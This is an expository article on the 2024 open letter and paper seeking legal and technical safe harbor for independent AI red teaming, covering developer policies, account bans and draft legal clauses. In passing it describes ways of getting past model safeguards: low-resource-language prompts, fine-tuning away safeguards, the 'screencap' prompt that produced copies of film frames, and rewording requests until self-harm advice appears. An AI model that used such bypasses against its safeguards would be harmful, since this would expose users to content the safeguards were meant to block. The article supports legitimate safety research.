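# The 2024 Campaign for a Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation

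## Testing AI systems from outside before March 2024

On 5 March 2024, a group of researchers published an open letter and a paper by 23 authors about the testing of AI systems by people outside the companies that make them. They asked those companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing released systems in good faith.

The campaign concerned AI systems that generate text or images in response to a typed request, called a prompt. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney test these systems before release with their own staff and often with invited evaluators. An outside researcher is anyone else who tests a system after its release, including academics, journalists and, in one case, a film artist. Much of this testing is called red teaming. In computer security, a red team is a group that an organization authorizes to attack its own defences.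 In AI, the term now covers almost any attempt to make a system fail or produce output it should refuse, and it often no longer implies authorization.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the campaign's paper, lists what outsiders had found by then. Some bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, by writing in languages with little training text. Others removed safeguards by slightly retraining models through the developer's own interface. A company could look for such flaws itself or invite others to do so, but a company that picks its own examiners has a conflict of interest. After the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute and a dozen other civil society groups objected to companies that "assign and mark their own homework".

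### Rules, accounts and enforcement

A developer governs the use of its system through two documents. The usage policy lists permitted and forbidden uses, and it generally forbids many that are legal. The terms of service are the contract a user accepts when signing up. Anyone who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms, and the developer can then close the account or sue. In every case of punished AI testing that Longpre and colleagues report, the developer suspended the tester's account; they name no tester who was sued.

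OpenAI used human reviewers and automated systems to catch violations, according to the technical document that accompanied GPT-4. Violations could lead to warnings, suspensions or bans. Most developers disclosed less about their methods. Suspended users also could not count on an appeal. OpenAI did not add a provision for appeals to its terms until November 2023, according to Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes in online contracts.

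Testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech in response to a cleverly worded prompt requires asking for hate speech, which the usage policy forbids. Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama 2 (the numbers that make up the trained model), so researchers could run the test on their own machines, where no one could close their account. A closed system runs on the developer's servers. Researchers were used to studying older internet services, such as search engines, which need no login, and social media sites, where many posts are public. A closed AI system requires an account and shows its output only to the account holder, so testers have to break the rule under their own login, where the developer can see it. Researchers often need the same account for unrelated work, so a ban can disrupt much more than the experiment that led to it.

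It is unclear how often developers punished outside testing. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. They also conceded that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

### What counts as good faith

A promise to spare researchers has to distinguish them from people who want the hate speech for its own sake, and the campaign took its test for this from US criminal law. In May 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability,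 in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of device, machine or online service, or of its users. Looking for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owners does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

Under the same department policy, violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge, and neither is embellishing a dating profile or using a pseudonym on a site that prohibits it. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before they charge anyone under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they plan to go against the section's advice.

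The policy left two gaps for people testing AI systems. First, it bound only federal prosecutors. A legal commentary on JD Supra pointed out that it had no effect on civil liability under the Act, so a company could still sue. Second, it covered only security. If a chatbot gives a teenager instructions for self-harm, that is not a security flaw in the ordinary sense, because nobody has broken in and no data has leaked.

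Longpre and colleagues therefore widened the definition to include attempts to elicit "any unwanted behavior in the AI system" that the developer's usage policy normally disallows, and called all of this safety research. Under this definition, researchers may look for the things that the policy forbids users to ask for. The wider definition is less precise. Engineers mostly agree on what a security hole is, but people often disagree about whether a given joke or picture is a flaw. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that definitions of good faith might have to change as new risks appear.

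### What a company could sue over

Two US statutes mattered most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) creates crimes and also allows civil suits over access to a computer without authorization or in excess of it. A developer could argue that someone who used its model in an unintended way had exceeded the access it granted, though it is unclear whether courts would accept that argument. The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States*. According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022), the Court held that the ban on unauthorized access does not cover people who are entitled to the data but access it for an impermissible purpose. A paying subscriber who types a forbidden prompt seems to fit that description, but the fit is weaker for someone who opens a new account after the developer has banned them. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium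 Copyright Act (DMCA) allows civil suits against people who circumvent technical measures controlling access to copyrighted works, and makes it a crime to do so willfully and for commercial gain. According to the blog post *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, it had hampered security researchers enough that they sought and won an exemption. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another exemption, for research on bias in generative AI.

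### Disputes over testing, December 2023 to February 2024

The campaign's paper identifies only one suspended tester, Reid Southen, a concept artist who had worked on *The Matrix Resurrections* and *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023 Midjourney, whose software turns prompts into pictures, was letting users try an early version of its sixth model. Southen found that short prompts naming a film returned images nearly identical to shots from it. Midjourney revoked his privileges and wiped his history that same day, according to the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, who wrote about the episode in his newsletter the next day. The Decoder's *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (2023) reported that Southen said the company had also removed him from its group on the chat service Discord, and that Midjourney had not responded to the criticism.

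Marcus and Southen then worked together for about two weeks and described their tests in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which IEEE Spectrum published in January 2024. The first prompts had named the films, which left open whether a user could copy one by accident. So they wrote prompts that named neither film nor character, and still got a recognizable Darth Vader and Luke Skywalker. Next they tried to get whole film frames without mentioning any film, and found that the single word "screencap" was enough. They collected hundreds of recognizable characters this way, and got similar results from OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3. They noted that their method could show that such copies occur but not how often.

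Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned both. According to the article, the company banned him three times in total and did not refund his subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues say such suspensions cost hundreds of dollars, and that a banned user cannot simply start again because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses.

Midjourney probably acted within its contract. Heidorn's *Full History of the Midjourney Terms of Service* reproduces the terms of August 2022, which let the company ban anyone at any time for any reason, without a refund for the current billing period, and limited each user to one account. If the last rule still applied in December 2023, Southen's second and third accounts broke it regardless of how he used them. He also departed from the customs of the security field by posting his images on X at once. A security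 researcher would normally tell the company first and withhold the details, usually for 90 days. Midjourney, however, offered outsiders no safe harbor with rules that he could have followed.

Midjourney then changed its terms. Open Terms Archive's *Memo copywriting* dates the change to 23 December 2023. The new terms forbade users "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and threatened those who did with legal action or a permanent ban. Previously, Midjourney had threatened legal action only when an infringement cost it money.

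In the older threat, Midjourney warned that if a user's knowing infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Almost the same words appear in the August 2022 text that Heidorn reproduces, which dates from some sixteen months before Southen's tests. The Decoder nevertheless reported the threat on 26 December as a new passage, added after the complaints, and Longpre and colleagues also quote it in describing how Midjourney had updated its terms. The only new part in December was the flat prohibition. By March 2024 Midjourney had replaced the jokey language with more lawyerly clauses, according to TechCrunch's *Midjourney bets it can beat the copyright police* (2024). The prohibition is still in Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 27 May 2026.

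The timing suggests that Midjourney made the change with testers in mind, and Marcus and Southen thought it could be read as discouraging or even prohibiting red teaming. But the company was already facing a lawsuit from artists, so it may have wanted to shift responsibility for infringing images to its users. Either way, researchers testing whether the system would copy images had to try to make it do so, and had to hope that Midjourney would not count this as trying to infringe.

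The other dispute began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. The Times filed exhibits in which OpenAI's software had reproduced its stories nearly verbatim, in some cases when prompted with just an article's first few words. OpenAI called this testing "hacking" in February 2024, when it asked the court to dismiss parts of the suit. Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* quotes the newspaper's lead counsel, who replied that the Times was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" of copying.

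OpenAI's accusation is fairly weak evidence that researchers were in legal danger. OpenAI made it as a defendant trying to narrow a case, and the Times was collecting evidence for a lawsuit, which did not closely fit the Justice Department's idea of good faith. Still, a leading developer had told a court that prompting its product to find a flaw was the kind of conduct the CFAA exists to punish. Longpre and colleagues cited the accusation as a sign that the legal risk was more than theoretical, and a graduate student without lawyers might well have concluded the same.

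### Earlier proposals

Security researchers had faced such threats long before. As late as 2021, the state of Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had flagged a security flaw in a state website. By then, many companies had published vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out what outsiders may test and how and when they must report what they find. Researchers who follow the policy get a safe harbor, a promise that the company will not take legal action against them. Some companies also pay a bug bounty, a reward for each flaw reported. By early 2024, several AI developers had adopted parts of this system, but their promises covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to make the final decision on whether a tester had acted in good faith.

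The idea that the same bargain might work for other kinds of flaw was several years old. Amit Elazari, who studied the law of bug bounties, argued in 2018 for extending them to bad algorithms. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in automated systems, took up the idea in 2022 with a study of how security practices could be applied to disclosing algorithmic harms. It also wanted independent audits that involved the communities an algorithm affects, and legal protection for auditors of proprietary systems.

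The closest legal model came from the study of social media. Platforms had also used their terms of service against researchers, suspending accounts and sending cease-and-desist letters. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts behind a New York University project on political advertising. In January 2022 Alex Abdo and colleagues at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, proposed a legal safe harbor for researchers and journalists who study platforms. The proposal centered on setting conditions for how research is done without restricting who may do it. Researchers would not need prior approval, but anyone claiming the protection would have to be able to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules. Abdo and colleagues argued that this design would not help malicious users, who would fail the test and remain as liable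 as before. The 2024 campaign adopted this reasoning for its proposed promise not to sue, and the Knight Institute published the campaign's announcement on its site.

This reasoning is harder to apply to account suspensions. A court can review a researcher's conduct a year later, but a developer's moderation system has to decide whether to suspend an account while prompts are still coming in, with little information about who is sending them. Some earlier proposals approached that problem by screening who gets access. In 2022, a Stanford group suggested that an independent board review requests for deeper access to AI models, and in 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed a dedicated research interface, also with independent review.

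In July 2023, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Almost a year later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) judged in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that few of the signatories had kept this pledge. All three had helped write the campaign's paper, so they had a stake in the issue. Their judgment is also arguable because the pledge was loosely worded. A company could pay bounties for security bugs, keep its ban on all other testing, and still claim to have encouraged third-party discovery.

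The Hacking Policy Council, a coalition that works on security research law, came closest to the campaign's position. In a December 2023 statement, it asked governments to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming". By custom in the security field, researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company does not retaliate against them for reporting it. The Council thought both customs should "eventually" apply to reports of AI misalignment, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend.

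## The open letter, its evidence and its signatories

The open letter of 5 March 2024, posted on MIT's website, contained an argument and two demands, and anyone who agreed could sign it. The accompanying paper presented the evidence and developed the demands in more detail.

### The argument and the two demands

*ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, by Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues, lists the letter's three main points: high-impact generative AI systems need independent evaluation, developers' policies can discourage it, and developers should offer good-faith researchers basic protections and fairer access. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) wants communities to be able to find and reduce flaws in the AI systems that affect them.

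Longpre and colleagues argued for independent evaluation partly because ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users, and a developer's own safety staff might be too few and too alike to represent such a varied public. Outside researchers' findings had also already informed policy debates about the relative safety of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones.

The drafters pointed to social media as an example of what restrictive policies can do. They did not want AI companies to repeat an era in which independent research was often marginalized, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The paper by Longpre and colleagues cites a 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. Longpre and colleagues had no such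 count for AI, but they found that six developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney) prohibited in their terms many of the tests that had already exposed flaws, such as tricking a chatbot past its safeguards.

The drafters went further in the letter, writing that companies' terms deter malicious use but "offer no exemption for independent good faith research". That was slightly too strong, since Longpre and colleagues named Cohere and OpenAI as exceptions in their announcement the same day, though they said it was unclear exactly which activities the two companies protected.

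The letter first demanded a legal safe harbor that "would indemnify good faith independent AI safety, security, and trustworthiness research", provided that researchers followed well-established vulnerability disclosure rules. Its second demand was for "more equitable access", with companies letting independent reviewers handle researchers' applications to evaluate their systems. The drafters expected this to protect researchers who follow the rules from suspension and to ease the worry that companies choose their own evaluators. They called their demands "simple policy changes", according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*.

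"Indemnify" was an odd word for the first demand. It usually means to cover someone's losses, such as legal bills, but the paper's sample promise commits a developer only to not suing the researcher and to vouching for them if someone else sues. The abstract of the March version also used "indemnifying". *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the conference version, uses only "protecting" in its abstract, which fits the proposal better.

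The letter and the paper differ more on the second demand. Under the letter's proposal, researchers would apply for protection from suspension, and an independent reviewer would assess their applications. In the paper, Longpre and colleagues ask for a full technical safe harbor, a promise by developers to make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used in good-faith research. That promise includes independent review of applications, an appeals process, and the reinstatement of wrongly penalized researchers.

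A developer could therefore satisfy the letter by handing its researcher access program to outside reviewers, and still suspend everyone who tests without applying. That would fall well short of the paper's proposal. The letter introduced the fuller proposal, so signatories could read it, but they signed the narrower request.

Both documents asked for voluntary steps. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues defended this with an idea from the Algorithmic Justice League's study of bug bounties. The idea is that a company that creates a channel for reports of harmful flaws may also develop the capacity to act on them, which could lead to deeper changes.

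### Drafters, recipients and publication

Researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford drafted the letter, according to the journalist Lucas Mearian. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of ARVA co-wrote it, and a grant from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation helped pay for ARVA's time. Eight of the paper's authors wrote the announcement. Shayne Longpre, the lead author, was a doctoral student at MIT, and the other seven included professors of computer science and a law student.

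The paper had 23 authors. Twenty-two came from eleven universities, ARVA and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The other, Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney had banned, listed no affiliation. None listed any of the developers as an employer.

According to Mearian, the letter went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. DailyAI also names Midjourney among the companies the signatories called on. It is unclear whether Inflection and Cohere, whose policies the paper also examines, received a copy.

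Longpre and colleagues had shown a draft of the paper to at least one developer before the launch, since OpenAI widened its safe harbor in response to it in late January 2024. In July 2024 the paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. Its title there begins with "Position", a label for papers that argue for a view. Longpre and colleagues were scheduled to present it orally on 23 July, in a session of position papers on how researchers do machine learning. Acceptance shows that reviewers thought the argument worth hearing, but it probably adds little to the evidence behind it, much of which came from private conversations that reviewers could not check.

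### Who signed

DailyAI reported over 100 signatories on 7 March, two days after the letter's release. Mearian reported more than 150, and ETCentric more than 300 as of the week before its report. In their 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote that over 350 people had signed in March. These figures are compatible because the letter stayed open for signatures.

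The signatories included researchers, academics, creatives, journalists and legal professionals, according to ETCentric. DailyAI names six of them:

- Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford and one of the paper's authors
- Julia Angwin, a journalist who has won a Pulitzer Prize
- Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory
- Deb Raji, a Mozilla fellow
- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament
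- Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University

Some signatories had worked on the problem for years. Raji had co-written the Algorithmic Justice League's bug bounty study, and DiResta had co-written a 2022 article calling for social media platforms to be opened up to researchers. Longpre and colleagues cite both works.

DailyAI mentions no developer among the signatories and does not identify any of the six people it names as a developer's employee. It is unclear whether any of the several hundred others worked for one. Few employees may have wanted to sign, because they would have been publicly asking their own company to give up a legal claim. The signatures are good evidence that the demands had support in several professions, but much weaker evidence of the problem itself, since someone could sign without ever having tested an AI system or lost an account.

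### The survey of seven developers

The paper's most systematic evidence is a comparison of what seven developers offered outside researchers and disclosed about their enforcement. It gives each developer's flagship system a full mark, a partial mark or none in each of eight columns. The paper defines most of the marks in an appendix and links to the policy documents behind many of them.

| Column | Full mark | Partial mark |
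|---|---|---|
| Public access | The system has a public API (an interface through which other programs can query it) or is open | No definition |
| Deep access | The developer gives some access beyond the system's final outputs | No definition |
| Researcher access | The developer runs a researcher access program | Researchers get some access, with caveats |
| Bug bounty | The developer pays for reports of security flaws | No definition |
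| Safe harbor | A legal safe harbor covers flaws in the model beyond security research | The developer makes some form of commitment to exempt research |
| Enforcement process | The developer gives significant detail on how it enforces its usage policy | No definition |
| Justification | The developer tells users specifically why a prompt broke the rules | The developer gives some detail, but nothing specific to the prompt |
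| Appeal | Users can appeal against enforcement | No definition |

The appendix also has a column for whether the developer publishes a usage policy, and all seven did. Longpre and colleagues gave these marks for the rest:

| Developer and system | Public access | Deep access | Researcher access | Bug bounty | Safe harbor | Enforcement process | Justification | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
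| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Full | Partial | Full | Full | Partial | Full | None | Partial |
| Google, Gemini | Full | None | None | Full | None | None | Partial | None |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | None | None | Partial | None | Partial | Full | None | None |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None | None | None | None | None | None | Partial | Partial |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial | None | None | None |
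| Midjourney, version 6 | None | None | None | None | None | None | None | Partial |
| Cohere, Command | Full | None | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |

No developer got full marks for its safe harbor, its justifications or its appeals. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a later Stanford HAI policy brief, likewise found that none of seven top developers offered comprehensive protection for third-party research.

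The four partial marks for safe harbors cover quite different arrangements. Anthropic and Meta had security promises that let the company decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, though Meta's also covered some attacks specific to AI, such as extracting training data from Llama 2. In January, OpenAI had extended its promise to some research on model safety.

Cohere's usage policy stated that "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable", though the company had made no legal promise. Testers had to immediately report any output that broke the rules, and could use it only to document the attack responsibly. This permission was in some ways more useful to an outside researcher than a security safe harbor, because a test the policy allows does not break the contract, which gives the company less reason to suspend the account or sue. But Cohere did not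 promise to refrain from either, and a researcher could not be sure what counted as documenting an attack responsibly.

The marks do not always match what the authors wrote elsewhere:

- Anthropic has no bug bounty in the table, but the main text includes it among the companies with one. The announcement leaves Anthropic out of its list of bounties, which supports the table.
- Google has no safe harbor in the table, but both the main text and the announcement credit it with legal protection for security research.
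- Cohere has a full mark for researcher access, but under the appendix's criteria only OpenAI and Meta had such programs, Anthropic had a limited one, and the rest had none. The appendix also states that Cohere had no safe harbor, just before it quotes the permission that seems to explain its partial mark.
- OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney have partial marks for appeals, where the appendix gives them full ones. The same happens with OpenAI's deep access, which consisted of the model's scores for the five likeliest next pieces of text.

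Most of these discrepancies are minor. Google's matters more because, if the text is right, five of the seven developers, not four, had some kind of safe harbor. None had a full one in either case, so the main finding doesn't change.

A larger limitation is that the survey mostly measures published policies. OpenAI gave more detail about its enforcement than most developers did and often enforced its rules laxly, whereas Midjourney disclosed almost nothing and, as far as the authors knew, suspended more researchers than any other company. Meta's row is also hard to compare with the others because researchers could run Llama 2 themselves, so the company's silence about account enforcement mattered less to them. They still depended on the model's license, which, according to the paper, would end if someone used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

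The paper also cites an earlier audit, the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers on average met only 25% of the criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation. This result supports the survey but is not an independent check, because Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and Percy Liang worked on both.

Longpre and colleagues contrast these policies with the developers' public support for outside testing. OpenAI had written that it was important for the broader world to be able to evaluate its products, but it did not reply when the authors emailed to ask whether its usage policy exempted research. Google had promised to expand its bug bounties to reward research on AI safety. Both companies' statements are hard to reconcile with a ban on testing by outsiders. The statements quoted from Inflection and Anthropic conflict less with such a ban. Inflection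 had praised red teaming by experts it commissioned, and Anthropic had said it planned to let an external organization evaluate its models. Both could do this and still forbid everyone else to test.

### What researchers reported

The authors relied on their own experience and on informal discussions with colleagues to find out how the policies worked in practice. They knew of four developers that had suspended researchers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney). They called Midjourney "the most prolific", but didn't say how many suspensions any of the four had made.

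The authors withheld most details, so outsiders cannot tell what most of the suspended researchers were testing, whether they had told the developer about it, or whether they regained their accounts. The exception is Southen, whose case fits the authors' complaint that suspensions came without warning or justification.

Little can be concluded from the absence of Google, Meta and Cohere from the list, either. Longpre and colleagues report that most outside testing was of Meta's and OpenAI's models, so Google and Cohere may have had fewer testers to suspend. Midjourney suspended the most researchers even though it was not one of the main subjects of study. That suggests stricter enforcement, but the evidence is weak without counts.

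The authors sorted their own and their colleagues' experiences into six themes. The first was a chilling effect on research. Researchers hesitate to risk their accounts, and many wait to see what happens when someone else tries a kind of test, then closely copy that person's methods.

A second chilling effect was on disclosure. Without guidance on what they could publish, some researchers shared their findings with only a few close contacts. This made the work difficult for others to reproduce and delayed public knowledge of the most sensitive flaws.

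The third theme was an incentive to study the wrong problems. A researcher who fears a ban may choose mild prompts over offensive or dangerous ones, or study text when images or a model's use of software tools would reveal more. If this is common, the bans distort research in a way outsiders can't easily see, because the researcher still publishes a paper.

The fourth concern was favoritism. Researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programs, while applicants without connections might never hear back. The authors acknowledged that a backlog of applications might explain part of this. The impression is weak evidence of favoritism, but developers did little to dispel it, since they had no obligation to answer applicants or explain rejections.

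Fifth, researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, which kinds of red teaming were acceptable, and whether to release the prompts that worked. Companies also differed in how they handled reports and how likely they were to respond.

The last theme was the choice between open and closed systems. Researchers preferred to test products with millions of users, where a flaw does immediate harm, but rigorous work often requires access that the makers of those products rarely give. A researcher may want the model's internal scores, the version from before its safety training, or a fixed version that the company will not change during an experiment. When a closed chatbot refuses a request, researchers sometimes cannot tell whether a separate filter blocked the prompt, the model declined, or the website cut off the answer. Neither of the promises the campaign sought would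 solve this, since a developer could stop suing and suspending people without giving anyone deeper access.

Researchers also worried that breaking the terms might hurt their chances of getting a job at the companies, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk by one of the paper's authors on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organization. A safe harbor would not help much with that worry either, because a company can decline to hire someone without giving a reason.

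Longpre and colleagues called their sample imperfect. It consisted of people who had chosen to do safety research, and left out those who had decided against it, had no access to the systems, or had stayed away because they were unsure of their legal position. The people left out are those a chilling effect would have affected most, so the paper probably understates the problem. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the authors were campaigning for a remedy and talking to their own colleagues, who may have been more likely than other researchers to have had trouble with developers or to worry about it. It is hard to say which bias is larger, because the paper does not give the number of people consulted or how many raised each theme.

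A skeptic could also point out that the terms of service had not stopped outsiders from finding ways past the safeguards of released models. The paper's own bibliography lists dozens of studies that did so, mostly from 2023, and several of the paper's authors had written such studies themselves. Zheng-Xin Yong, for example, was the lead author of the work on getting past GPT-4's safeguards in languages with little training text.

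Longpre and colleagues argue that fear prevents some research, delays some, and steers some toward safer subjects. If fear has this effect, researchers should study riskier subjects more often on Llama 2, where nobody can suspend them, than on closed systems. Longpre and colleagues did not make this comparison, and its result would be ambiguous because Llama 2 also gives researchers the deeper access that many of them need. In an appendix, they acknowledged that others might weigh the risk of misuse differently, and that the trade-offs "deserve more empirical analysis".

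## The proposed promise not to sue researchers

Longpre and colleagues drafted a legal safe harbor that developers could copy into their own policies. In the opening sentence, the developer promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. The word "threaten" matters because a company can deter a researcher without suing, for example by sending a cease-and-desist letter, as social media platforms have done.

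The four more specific clauses that follow closely resemble wording already common in computer security, including HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, a model text from a company that runs bug bounties for other organizations. Longpre and colleagues mainly widened the scope from security research to all research that meets their broader definition of good faith.

### The four clauses

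In the first clause, the developer gives up claims under section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans circumventing access controls. A developer might otherwise argue that a chatbot's safety filter is an access control and that getting past it with a prompt is circumvention. The argument looks weak, because the statute concerns access to copyrighted works and a safety filter mainly limits what the chatbot writes. The clause does not affect anyone else's copyright, so if an image generator reproduces a film frame, as Midjourney's did for Reid Southen, the studio can still bring its own claim.

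The second clause declares the research "authorized" under the CFAA, the anti-hacking statute, and similar state laws. Because the CFAA penalizes access without authorization, this removes the main thing a developer would have to prove. The clause is useful even though the Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren*. The Court asked whether the gates to a computer, or to an area of it, were "up or down" for the user, but it left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contract terms do too. The Knight First Amendment Institute also thought it unclear what would happen if a company expressly revoked a user's authorization after a violation. A developer that has declared the research authorized would have difficulty relying on either uncertainty.

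However, this clause is too narrow. It authorizes "your security research", whereas the third clause refers to "model research" and the fourth to "good faith research". The authors evidently meant all three terms to cover the same work, but a developer's lawyer could argue that asking a chatbot for hate speech is not security research. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a later model text, avoids this problem by authorizing "Good Faith AI Research".

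The third clause covers breach of contract, the most likely claim. However courts interpret the two statutes, someone who asks for forbidden output has broken the usage policy. Under this clause, the developer waives any restriction in its terms that would prohibit the research, but only for that research. Using the same account to write spam would still be a breach. The developer could also still close the account without suing, so the authors proposed a separate promise about suspensions.

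In the fourth clause, the developer promises that if someone else sues the researcher, it will "take steps to make known" that the researcher acted in good faith. This might help persuade a court, but it does not stop the lawsuit or pay for a lawyer. The draft does not define the steps. Meta's *Terms & conditions* for its bug bounty are slightly more specific, promising to inform "either the public or the court" that the program authorized the research.

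The draft lacks two protections that some companies give security researchers. GitHub and Meta both promise not to report researchers who meet their conditions to law enforcement. It is unclear whether the draft's phrase "any legal action" would include a complaint to the police. Both companies also cover accidental or good-faith violations of their rules. The draft protects only researchers who comply, so, read literally, it would not protect someone who misunderstood a rule.

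### The researcher's duties

In return, the researcher accepts these duties:

- Test only the systems that the developer has placed in scope.
- Report any vulnerability promptly.
- Keep the details confidential for an agreed period after the report, usually 90 days, and do not release them at all if that would break the law.
- Do not violate privacy, disrupt systems, destroy data or harm other users' experience.
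- Do not intentionally access, change or use other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

The authors explained in their announcement on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site that these duties protect users' privacy and prevent harm to users or disruption of the developer's business. The developer's commitments protect research even when the results expose the company to criticism.

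The 90-day period also helps researchers by limiting how long the developer can delay publication. Some companies set no such limit. Meta asks for "reasonable time" to investigate and fix the problem. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, researchers may not disclose anything until the company notifies them in writing. Anthropic adds that it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but researchers still cannot know in advance how long they will have to wait.

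The reporting duty fits some AI research poorly. A security researcher usually finds a specific vulnerability on a specific day, but someone studying whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women may have to compare thousands of answers, none of which is clearly a flaw by itself. Longpre and colleagues do not explain when such a researcher would have to report, or when the 90 days would begin.

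### Judging the research afterwards

Anyone who met these duties could claim the protection, including an artist such as Southen without a university affiliation, as in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2022 proposal. The institute argued that people without formal credentials do much useful research, and that "researcher" and "journalist" are hard to define. Letting platforms or the government define those words would also undermine the protection. The institute worried that a narrow legal definition might conflict with the First Amendment, though that concern does not apply to a company's voluntary promise.

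Judging a researcher's conduct afterwards prevents the developer from choosing its critics in advance, but the researcher may have to go through a lawsuit to prove that the developer should not have sued. The Knight First Amendment Institute expected platforms to raise many objections informally before any lawsuit, so some researchers would have to defend their projects to the company.

The institute drafted a statute, which courts would apply whether or not a platform agreed. But Longpre and colleagues asked for a voluntary promise, so a court would probably have to start from whatever the developer had written, including the "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith that Meta and Anthropic reserved. They thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that developers not have this power.

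The developer has a stake in whether the researcher is found to have acted in good faith. After an embarrassing publication, it could decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith, and then sue. In their announcement, Longpre and colleagues warned that leaving this decision to the developer could deter even good-faith security research, which these policies are supposed to encourage. A researcher deciding whether to start a project cannot predict how the developer will use its discretion.

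Developers have some reason to reserve the right to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. Someone might follow the written rules while planning to extort the company, and no list of rules can anticipate every trick. Companies outside AI development reserve this right too. GitHub, for example, keeps the sole right to decide whether a violation of its policy was accidental or in good faith. Anthropic reserves it too, but says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. This gives researchers some reassurance, though the company can still set the presumption aside.

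Companies can make the promise without the reservation. HackerOne's model text and *Safe Harbor*, a template from disclose.io, both omit it. HackerOne instead defines good-faith security research in the same terms as the U.S. Justice Department, which gives a court a definition to apply. Longpre and colleagues also left the reservation out of their draft. They did not name anyone to decide in the developer's place, so a court would presumably decide.

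Meta's wording would give a researcher facing a lawsuit slightly more to argue than Anthropic's would. As of May 2026, Meta promises not to sue only if it decides "in its sole discretion" that the researcher complied with its terms "in all respects". But the same terms also authorize testing under the CFAA and waive conflicting rules, and neither provision repeats that condition.

### A test for self-harm advice

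Suppose a developer has adopted the four clauses word for word and its disclosure policy covers its chatbot. A researcher wants to know whether the chatbot will give self-harm advice to a user who claims to be fifteen. It refuses her direct requests, so she rewords them until one works. She reports the prompt and the answer the same day, waits 90 days and publishes her findings.

She needs the waiver of the terms most, because the usage policy forbids what she asked for and the developer could otherwise sue her for breaking it. The CFAA clause prevents the developer from calling her access unauthorized if her test counts as "security research". If a court read that term narrowly, she could still rely on the opening promise, which covers any legal action over good-faith research. The DMCA clause prevents the developer from claiming that her rewording circumvented an access control. The fourth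 clause would matter if, for example, a company with a counseling app built on the same model sued her for damaging its business. The developer would have to vouch for her, but the lawsuit could continue.

Suppose she publishes after 30 days because she thinks teenagers are in danger. The draft has no exception for urgent risks, and all four clauses apply only while she complies with the policy. She therefore loses the whole promise, and the developer can sue her for breach of contract, though it might not win. The Knight First Amendment Institute thought researchers had strong arguments against enforcing terms that conflict with public policy, but that few could afford to test them in court.

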